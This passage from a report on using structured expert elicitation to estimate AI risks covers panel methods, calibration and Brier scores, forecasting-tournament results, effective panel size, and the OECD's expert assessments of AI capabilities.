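# When expert judgement is a workable method for AI evaluation and forecasting

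## What structured expert elicitation is and where AI evaluation uses it

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting probabilities or ranges of values from a panel of experts, along with each expert's reasoning, and combining the answers. Engineers, regulators and scientists use it when a decision needs a number that experiments and records can't supply in time, such as how likely a reactor pipe is to fail, how far melting ice will raise the sea, or, more recently, how much an AI system would help a criminal break into a company's network.

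The European Food Safety Authority has made structured expert elicitation part of its working rules, and its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lists the steps that every version needs. The organisers define the question exactly, choose people with the right expertise, decide what form the answers will take, review the evidence, ask the question in a way that limits psychological biases, and write down the experts' reasons. Carrying out every step in full takes a lot of time and money, so the guidance also allows lighter versions.

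Most consultation of experts is informal. An official calls someone she trusts, or a few specialists talk until they reach a view. Risk analysts call the second habit BOGSAT, for a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin (2005), in *Formal Expert Judgement*, describe informal judgement as resting on implicit, undocumented reasoning, which means that nobody else can check it. Vague wording makes the problem worse. Morgan gives an example in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk that draws on his own elicitations with climate scientists and engineers. When senior members of a US government science board put numbers on words such as "likely", the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about ten thousand.

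An opinion poll also asks everyone the same question, but its sample is meant to mirror a population. Morgan instead wants to capture the range of responsible judgement in a field, so he includes every major school of thought, however few people belong to it. Size alone does not distinguish an elicitation from a poll. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered 272 experts, as many as some surveys, but it asked each of them to spread probability over levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic, for a five-year period and under two scenarios, rather than just rate their concern.

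Grading individual AI answers is easy to confuse with elicitation because the same specialists often do both. A virologist who grades a model's reply to a laboratory question compares it with what she knows to be correct, and a colleague can grade the same reply and dispute her assessment. In an elicitation, she estimates something nobody has observed, such as the share of untrained people who would manage to grow a virus with the model's help. She may well use her grades as evidence for that estimate.

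### From RAND to reactor safety

The method goes back to the RAND Corporation, which worked almost exclusively for the US Air Force in the 1950s. Its researchers devised Delphi, in which experts answer written questionnaires anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) is an early account. Delphi was meant to avoid the problems of committ​ee discussion. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, cited studies in which the member who talked most swayed the group, with no significant link between that influence and competence. In his own small experiment, ten graduate students answered almanac questions, sometimes by questionnaire and sometimes in a structured discussion. The questionnaires did slightly better, if anything. However, Sackman (1974), also at RAND, called conventional Delphi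 unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*.

Work on nuclear safety then made the procedure stricter. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a reactor accident into smaller events and put a probability on each. Critics attacked this method, and according to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, the Commission responded by building a formal, documented process for its later study of five American plants. Even with a formal process, the choice of people mattered. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a large nuclear study that had to collect its expert judgements twice. The first attempt relied mainly on in-house experts and the project's own staff, and peer reviewers criticised it strongly. They much preferred the second, in which the organisers trained the experts in probability,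 questioned them individually and recorded the results. It produced about 1,000 probability distributions from about 40 people in universities, consulting firms and national laboratories.

### Why AI evaluators took it up

AI evaluators mostly run tests, typically benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Cybench, for example, measures how well a model performs on computer security tasks. Such a score describes what the model can do, but not how many criminals will use it, which targets they will choose, how well those targets will defend themselves or how much the damage will cost. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output. A risk model breaks a harmful scenario into steps, each with its own probability or quantity. The inference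 gap is the distance between what a test measures and the real-world quantity one wants to know.

Other industries close much of that gap with historical records. An insurer, for example, can check a flood model against past floods. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists, and waiting for one would mean letting catastrophes happen. The next best option would be to test every step of a scenario under near-real conditions, but Touzet and colleagues regard this as intractable, so the remaining option is to ask experts.

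*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, describes the growing use of elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations. It warns that relying too heavily on elicitation shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgement without reducing it. Morgan argues similarly that elicitation in any science should not be an inexpensive substitute for research, but is justified when a decision has to be made before the research is finished. Decisions about releasing an AI model are often like this, because a developer may have weeks to decide and a proper trial of what people can do with the model may take longer.

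### Three jobs

Some panels forecast a result that somebody will later measure, such as the highest score any model will have reached on Cybench by the end of next year. These forecasts are the easiest panel judgements to check, because the answer will be known on a set date and anyone can then compare it with what the panel predicted.

Other panels turn a test result into a real-world probability. For example, a panel might estimate how likely a criminal group is to get malicious software past a company's defences if it uses a model that can solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this method in detail. Its risk models often contain tens of uncertain values, and for each value the experts consider five levels of AI capability, each tied to a benchmark task. At each level they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest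 plausible figure, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. For a risk model with twenty such values, that comes to 400 numbers, and the procedure has two rounds.

These answers are much harder to check. Measuring how much an AI system raised the success rate of attacks requires knowing the success rate without it, and Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to become steadily harder to observe as attackers work AI into their ordinary operations. Trials that give some recruited participants access to the system and others none may then be the only direct evidence of uplift, which is how much access raises a person's chance of completing a task.

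The remaining job is deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold when the tests no longer separate models. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. For example, if every recent model scores close to full marks on a biology test, experts may have to judge whether a new one would give a beginner serious help in making a dangerous pathogen. The question needs more precise wording before anybody answers it, because published thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which Jackson and colleagues find too vague for consistent enforcement. If one panellist takes "meaningful" to be a tenfold rise in the chance of success and another takes it to be a rise of a fifth, they can agree about every fact and still vote differently, just as the science board's members did with "likely".

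The purpose also changes which part of the panel's answer matters. For ranking safeguards by usefulness, a rough estimate may be enough if it gets the order right. Checking a threshold may call for cautious assumptions and upper bounds. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of success and the panel's median estimate is 8%, but a quarter of its members say 20% or more. A developer that looked only at the median would conclude that the limit had been met and ignore the warnings the threshold was meant to catch.

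### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. A single answer cannot show whether someone is well calibrated, because an event with a 20% chance sometimes happens. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, meaning questions whose answers are now known.

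The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each question, write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability *p*, and square the difference. The score is the average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

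Suppose three forecasters each answer ten questions about whether a model will pass some test by a given date, and five of the ten events happen. Ada gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. Cleo sorts the events as Ben does but gives 99% and 1%.

| | Error on each question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.25 on all ten | 0.25 |
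| Ben | 0.04 on eight, 0.64 on two | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.0001 on eight, 0.9801 on two | about 0.20 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which tests the model will pass. Ben scores best because he is calibrated and can also tell likely events from unlikely ones. Cleo knows as much as Ben, but she loses about half of his advantage over Ada by claiming more certainty than her knowledge supports. Squaring the errors penalises her confident misses heavily. People therefore do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has an 80% chance expects a score of 0.16 by saying 80% and a worse score, about 0.20, by saying 99%.

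For estimates of quantities, the equivalent check is how often the true value falls outside the expert's range. If the ranges are meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, it should fall outside them 2% of the time. Morgan summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 such questions, in which people were generally overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow. Physicists have also been overconfident. For more than two decades, the error margins on the recommended values for the speed of light excluded the best value now available.

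### Domain experts and generalist forecasters

A panel needs knowledge of the subject and skill at expressing that knowledge as a probability, which Simola and colleagues call substantive and normative expertise. The same person may not have both. A domain expert, such as a virologist or a specialist in network attacks, knows the subject deeply. A generalist forecaster is skilled at assigning probabilities across many subjects but has no special knowledge of the one at hand. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

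A virologist can name the ways a beginner might fail at a laboratory step, but may never have had to estimate whether the chance of failure is 15% or 40%. A generalist would probably look for how often beginners fail at comparable work and adjust from there, but might miss a detail that makes this step different.

In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman point out that highly regarded experts are routinely no better than novices at making judgements. Yet organisers commonly select experts by reputation or experience. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required participants to have two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions, and neither criterion involves a track record of scored forecasts. Training can improve experts' judgements, and the organisers of the nuclear study found it necessary. It is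 less clear whether generalists can replace specialists. Jackson and colleagues accept that generalists compete well on some estimation tasks, but leave open whether they can usefully judge how a given AI capability affects a particular step of a cyberattack.

### What a usable estimate depends on

Even a careful procedure gives a useful number only if the question is one that people can learn to answer from experience. Bolger and Wright (2016) call this property learnability in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*. People can know a lot about a topic and still have little basis for predicting it. Morgan is more doubtful of expert predictions the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave, as it does in many AI misuse scenarios.

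There must also be enough experts, and they must be reasonably independent of one another. French, Hanea and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, note that shared knowledge and a common professional background make experts' answers correlated. Five people who trained in the same laboratory and read the same reports may provide little more information than one of them would alone.

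Finally, organisers need earlier forecasts, either to test panel members or to reuse in place of new answers. Bolger and Wright observe that there is usually little or no objective data on how well an expert performs, outside short-range work such as weather forecasting. Self-assessment is a poor substitute. Dalkey asked his respondents to rate their own competence and found no significant correlation between an individual's rating and accuracy, though subgroups with higher self-ratings did slightly better than the whole group.

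## Which questions about AI experts can have learned to answer

People learn to judge well in some jobs but not in others, even after decades of practice. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement failed. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition.

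### A regular environment and prompt feedback

The environment has to be regular, meaning that observable signs reliably indicate what happens next. To learn those signs, people also need long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked them about particular cases, the nurses described the cues they used, including several that the medical literature had not yet recorded. Stock traders fail the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict its performance.

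A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but over thousands of hands she can learn which bets pay. Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked" because people learn the wrong lessons from their experience in them.

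Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already used a similar idea to explain why decision researchers kept finding that experts made flawed judgements, while cognitive scientists kept finding that experts were far better than novices. Shanteau pointed out that the two groups had studied different jobs. The decision researchers had mostly chosen people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognitive scientists had chosen fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same.

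One review of the professions found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. The successful professions had more predictable outcomes, more repetition and better feedback.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may judge hard figures such as unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. A network security specialist may know from long practice whether a malicious email will get past a filter, but have no practice in estimating how many criminal groups will send one next year. She may feel equally sure of both answers, so the organisers can't use her confidence to decide which one to trust.

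The choice of question can matter more than the choice of expert. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) analysed forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found much larger differences between the tasks than between the forecasters. If the same is true for AI, finding a better panel will help little when the question is badly chosen.

### Political experts over five years and twenty-five

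Many questions about AI depend on what governments, companies and criminals decide to do, so the closest large body of evidence comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost two decades testing political experts and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the study collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, on subjects such as inflation, elections and war in Korea. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

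The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. The better group, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many sources and were comfortable with uncertainty. The worse group, whom he called hedgehogs, applied one favourite idea to everything, were far more likely to call something certain or impossible, and did worse than chance.

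Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment for these results. They thought large-scale history was too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead, which made the task "simply impossible". Tetlock draws a narrower conclusion. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), he, Karvetski and colleagues note that the 2005 results contained no evidence about forecasts more than five years ahead. They then scored some forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

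This is weak evidence. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects with known causes to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. They also acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a schedule that left participants little time to think. Even so, the nuclear result counts against the view that no one can forecast politics decades ahead. Feedback alone can't easily explain it, since none of these specialists could have practised on dozens of earlier 25-year forecasts. They probably did better because they understood what a country needs to build a bomb.

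### Mechanisms that experts understand

Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind by themselves, but experts can also calculate. A structural engineer can work out whether a new bridge will hold a load that no bridge has carried before, because she knows the relevant physical laws. In a structured elicitation, where people have to give reasons, this kind of thinking should matter at least as much as intuition.

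In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) examined how much expertise helps in safety engineering, where people have to estimate the chance of accidents too rare for statistics. They considered three advantages an expert might have over a layperson: private information, an understanding of causes, and general skill at forecasting.

Insurance underwriters regularly saw mortality data at work, but they were only slightly better than laypeople at judging mortality risks. When no one knows the answer until after the estimate, experts are no more accurate than laypeople, even though they give narrower ranges.

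Understanding causes is more useful. Engineers can model how a fire spreads or how a loaded structure bends by applying scientific principles to its current state. Rae and Alexander think the expert's advantage is greatest when a few physical laws from a single field cover the problem, and smallest when it is unclear what the model should include. In climate science, predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet is an example of the first, and predicting what governments will do about it is an example of the second. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms".

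Even this limited claim has critics. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher whom Rae and Alexander cite, held that a little knowledge of a subject improves forecasts but more adds nothing. The evidence against experts is thin too. Rae and Alexander discuss a review of eight studies that compared experts' risk judgements with laypeople's, but none showed how accurate either group was. Rae and Alexander therefore show that nobody has demonstrated much skill at estimating rare accidents, but not that nobody has any.

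### Four AI quantities

A forecaster who predicts next year's benchmark score learns the result on a set date, and the result leaves little room for argument if the question specifies the test version and how it will be run. She can practise on many other benchmarks at the same time, and past scores give her a trend to start from. However, the pace of progress can change, and scores stop rising once models approach full marks. Twenty benchmark questions that resolve in the same year also teach her less than twenty independent questions would, because one advance in training can raise every score.

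**The success of one attack step with AI help.** Security testers can learn part of what they need to judge whether a criminal group would get malicious software past a company's defences. Companies hire these testers to attack their systems, and the testers quickly find out whether an attempt worked. The mechanism is also local in Rae and Alexander's sense, since a tester can explain why a particular defence would stop a particular file.

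Other feedback on attacks can mislead because defenders see the attacks they catch but may never hear about the ones they miss. A specialist who learns mainly from caught attacks could therefore overrate the defences. Uplift, meaning how much a model helps attackers, is even harder to learn from experience because developers may release a stronger model before anyone has compared enough attacks with and without the current one.

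Organisers can reduce this problem by first asking for the success rate without AI, where the experts have most experience, and then running a small trial to estimate how much AI changes it. The breakdown of the attack into steps may still be wrong, a danger Rae and Alexander raise about splitting any problem into parts. If AI lets attackers skip the step, even an accurate estimate of its difficulty is of little use.

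**The yearly rate of AI-caused catastrophe.** Experts get almost no feedback on this rate. Suppose an expert considers it equally likely that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year or 0.1% a year. The probability of ten years without one is about 90% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower, so after ten such years her confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to only about 52%. The real rate would also be changing as AI systems improved, so she could infer even less about the eleventh year from the first ten.

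There is also no local mechanism to reason from, because the answer depends on technology, politics and human error all over the world. Rae and Alexander describe a similar situation with safety-critical software, where standards set target failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate. They argue that an expert who signs off on such a figure is really endorsing the design and the process behind it. A panel that puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% may likewise be expressing trust in developers and their safeguards.

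Organisers can at least check whether such answers are consistent. If the chance of an event is *f* in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% yearly risk accumulates to 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. An expert who gives 1% for next year and 1% for the next 25 years has probably made this mistake, unless she expects the danger to disappear after the first year. Correcting it makes her answers consistent, but her original 1% may still be wrong.

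**The arrival date of human-level AI.** Experts have no earlier arrivals to learn from, because human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. A forecast is shown to be wrong if its date passes without that arrival, but an expert who forecasts 2040 or 2060 may have to wait many years to find out. Later panels have repeatedly asked experts for such dates, and the answers show how opinion changes but not who is right.

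People also disagree about what would count as human-level AI. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined historical long-range forecasts, it found that they were often worded too imprecisely to assess. One way to avoid this problem is to name a judge. For example, participants in a large 2022 tournament had to predict whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. That question will have a clear answer, but it required them to forecast Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

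### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That tournament is the best available test of how well people answer questions like these. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either domain experts or superforecasters. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for written reasons that helped others predict better.

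The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

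| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we score the Olympiad forecast as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

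The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four results, but it is hard to say how much that proves, because all four depended on how fast AI models improved and so are closer to a single event. If the four were independent, one could multiply each group's probabilities together, and the experts' product would be about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence for the experts. For a single event, the comparison is between the groups' average probabilities, and the experts' average is only about 2.5 times the superforecasters'.

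The climate questions give another reason for caution. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and here the domain experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. They may have known more about AI, or they may have been more optimistic about technology in a period when optimism about AI was correct.

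Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse than both groups, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. Knowledge or forecasting skill clearly helped, but the results give little reason to prefer a virologist to a superforecaster, or the reverse, on short-run questions in general.

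The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either. Kahneman and Klein report a similar pattern across 136 comparisons of human and mechanical judgement, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical method won in about half of them, most of the rest were draws, and the human judges won in only eight. Kahneman and Klein explain that when the useful signs are weak, a formula applies them more consistently than people do.

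The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the algorithm that predicted no change, but it did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

If people who forecast benchmark scores well were also more trustworthy about catastrophe, organisers could use questions that have feedback to choose experts for questions that don't. To look for signs of this, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-run beliefs were all close to zero and not statistically significant. The most accurate people were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

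*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that discussion hardly brought participants' beliefs closer together over the months of the tournament, despite the rewards for persuasive reasoning. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a critical essay on the tournament, describes the long-range answers as more like an opinion poll than predictions. That seems fair for now, because the answers record what informed people believed in 2022 and no one can yet score them.

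A good objection to the more pessimistic readings of these results is that the tournament had only 38 questions, many of them about things that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that the simple algorithms did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. A rule that predicts no change does well on such questions, but it would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose faster than either group expected. The tournament therefore doesn't show that a simple rule would beat experts on fast-moving AI questions.

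The small number of questions also weakens the finding about long-run beliefs. A score based on at most 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflected lasting skill, and the true correlation between skill and concern about some risk was 0.3. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.15, which is roughly the margin of error with 169 people, so the tournament could easily have missed the link.

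Still, the tournament provides no evidence that experts who did well on benchmark questions are better judges of catastrophe, and an organiser would need that evidence to justify giving them more say about it. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use it to find out whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

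## How many experts a panel needs and how many exist

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Combining answers helps because people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Adding more people to a panel doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

### Why extra experts add less and less

Suppose ten virologists estimate what share of beginners could grow a virus with an AI model's help. All ten have read the same trial, which recruited unusually able beginners, so all ten estimates are too high. Each virologist also makes errors of her own, perhaps because she gives too much weight to one clumsy student she taught. Averaging the ten estimates shrinks the individual errors but not the shared one.

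Write σ² for the variance of each expert's error, which measures how far off she tends to be, and *r* for the correlation between any two experts' errors. If *r* is 0.3, we can think of 30% of the variance as shared and 70% as individual. The average of *n* experts' answers then has an error with variance:

σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding experts shrinks the second term towards zero and does nothing to the first. For *m* fully independent experts, *r* is zero and the variance is σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective panel size, the number of fully independent experts who would carry as much information as the actual panel:

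effective panel size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this equivalence and called the upper bounds it implies "remarkably low". The panel's effective size never exceeds 1/*r*, however many experts join.

| Experts on the panel | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
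| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 5 experts to 50 reduces the typical error of the average by about 16%, compared with 68% if the experts were independent.

The formula assumes that every expert is equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. In real panels both vary, and organisers can take advantage of that. For example, five specialists from one research community whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.7 independent experts. Adding five more from the same community would raise the figure to 1.8. Adding five from a different community instead would raise it to 2.9, if their errors correlate at 0.5 with each other but only 0.1 with those of the first group.

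An outsider can therefore improve a panel more than a better-informed insider. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a model by Robin Hogarth in which adding people who lower the panel's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. But if one expert's typical error is twice another's and their errors are independent, a plain average of their answers is slightly worse than the better expert's answer alone.

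The value of *r* in practice is hard to know. In one experiment that Broomell and Budescu recount, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages of advertising the magazine would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

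The formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, so figures that measure agreement between their answers probably make panels look worse than they are. Two excellent forecasters agree largely because they are both right. An organiser needs questions with known answers to measure the correlation between errors, and those are scarce for AI risk. The 0.3 in the table is only an illustration.

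Broomell and Budescu also built a model of why experts agree. The most important factor was how strongly the pieces of evidence correlate. One security specialist may rely on an AI model's Cybench score and another on its score in a different hacking test, but if the same AI models do well on both, the two specialists will reach similar conclusions. Another factor was carelessness, which lowers the correlation between experts' judgements because random errors differ from person to person. Wide disagreement on a panel may therefore come from diverse views or from random error.

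### What the guidance recommends

Most published advice on panel size falls between 4 and 12 people. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, cite simulations and experiments in which 5 to 12 people gave a fairly stable average. With fewer than 5, one extreme answer could shift the result, and beyond 12, each extra person added very little.

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The advice is to use at least five experts for this method, and in theory there is no maximum. Methods that rely on long discussions need smaller groups, because a facilitator can't easily manage a conversation among thirty people. Hanea and colleagues say the current advice for all the main methods is to use 4 to 10 experts for practical reasons, plus a few spares in case people drop out.

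Other recommendations have less evidence behind them. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* reports that a group of practitioners felt, without having measured it, that a panel needs at least six members, because critics might otherwise question its robustness, and that the benefit of adding people starts to fall after 12. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* lists recommendations of at least four, three to five, and six to 12 experts, and adopts a target of eight.

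Medical researchers sometimes use fewer experts. *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures*, an expert elicitation on how hospitals spot spinal fractures on scans, defends panels of three when few people know the subject. It also mentions cost-effectiveness studies that relied on a single expert for lack of time, and calls this bad practice.

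The advice to stop at about 12 experts makes sense if their errors are moderately correlated. At *r* = 0.3, twelve experts are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.3. At *r* = 0.1, twelve are equivalent to 5.7 and twenty-four to 7.3. An organiser who has found people with different training and evidence therefore has a reason to keep recruiting past 12.

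A larger panel is also more likely to include minority views. Suppose a quarter of a field believes that a model is far more dangerous than the rest think. A randomly chosen panel of five would include none of them about 24% of the time, and a panel of ten about 6% of the time. Leaving out a minority view matters most when a panel is checking a capability threshold.

### People who know both the risk and AI

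Even a panel of five to twelve people can be hard to fill, because some AI questions have very few candidates. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered domain experts the most valid human source of estimates, but scarce. They also thought that experts need to know enough about both their domain and AI development to give meaningful estimates. People with both kinds of knowledge are rarer still.

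Uplift depends on how well the model's abilities address the beginner's difficulties, and an expert on one may not know enough about the other. A microbiologist knows where beginners go wrong in the laboratory, but if she last tried an AI model two years ago, she may not know whether a current one can look at a photograph of a failed culture and explain what happened. An AI researcher may know that it can, but not whether beginners fail because they lack an explanation or because their hands are unsteady.

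The participants gave an informed impression rather than a count. Jackson and colleagues expect practical understanding of AI to spread, which would ease the shortage. But the models keep changing, so the microbiologist would have to keep her knowledge of them up to date.

Organisers could instead seat the microbiologist and the AI researcher on the same panel and let them teach each other. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, has tried something similar.

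### The OECD's attempt to enlarge a panel

The OECD wanted to tell governments how AI compares with human skills. In a 2016 pilot, it asked computer scientists whether the technology of the time could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. The experts spent two days going through 113 questions together. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD then repeated the exercise and extended it to PISA, its test for 15-year-olds, and to tasks from various occupations.

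The pilot and its follow-up relied on a core group of 10 to 15 experts. The OECD tried to recruit a much larger group for the PISA science questions, to find out whether this was feasible and would give different or more robust results. It drew up a list of 170 experienced computer scientists from 19 countries and also looked for graduate students through university forums.

| | Experienced, recommended by the core group | Experienced, found by the OECD | Graduate students |
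|---|---|---|---|
| Approached | 119 | 51 | Not known |
| Replied | 34 | 10 | 19 |
| Completed the survey | 13 | 5 | 15 |

Only 18 of the 170 experienced scientists completed the survey, and students made up almost half of the final group of 33. The OECD had hoped to add more people like its core group, but many of those it added were at the start of their careers.

Baret and colleagues report that the smaller group's combined results were similar to those of the larger one, as one would expect from the formula for effective panel size. This doesn't show that either group was right, because both could share the same errors. Baret and colleagues concluded that repeating a large survey every few years would be very difficult, if feasible at all, and that even the small group took far more time and money than they had expected.

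The experts also failed to reach an overall consensus in their ratings in any of the studies, and kappa, a standard statistical measure of agreement, was generally low. Agreement on the literacy questions increased between the pilot and the follow-up studies, but agreement on numeracy did not. This is striking because the experts' main task was to judge what AI could already do, not to forecast, and somebody could in principle have found the answers by building and testing a system.

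However, the experts' written reasons and their discussion in 2021 showed broad agreement about what AI could do with the numeracy questions. Their ratings differed because some had rated a system built to answer just those questions, while others had imagined a system with general numerical ability. Adding more experts would not have fixed that, because new members would have read the question in the same two ways.

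Some of the disagreement came from gaps in what each expert knew. A specialist in language processing might not have heard about recent progress in computer vision and so underrate AI on questions with pictures. In the meetings, the experts swapped references to recent results and said how they would change their answers. This suggests that experts who each have part of the necessary knowledge can partly substitute for one who has all of it, if they have time to talk. However, none of them revised their ratings when the OECD invited them to do so afterwards.

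The references the experts exchanged were mostly benchmark results and other direct tests of AI systems. The OECD eventually decided to collect those tests itself and use experts mainly to select and interpret them, though it still saw a use for expert judgement where no direct test exists.

### What a broad definition of "expert" buys and costs

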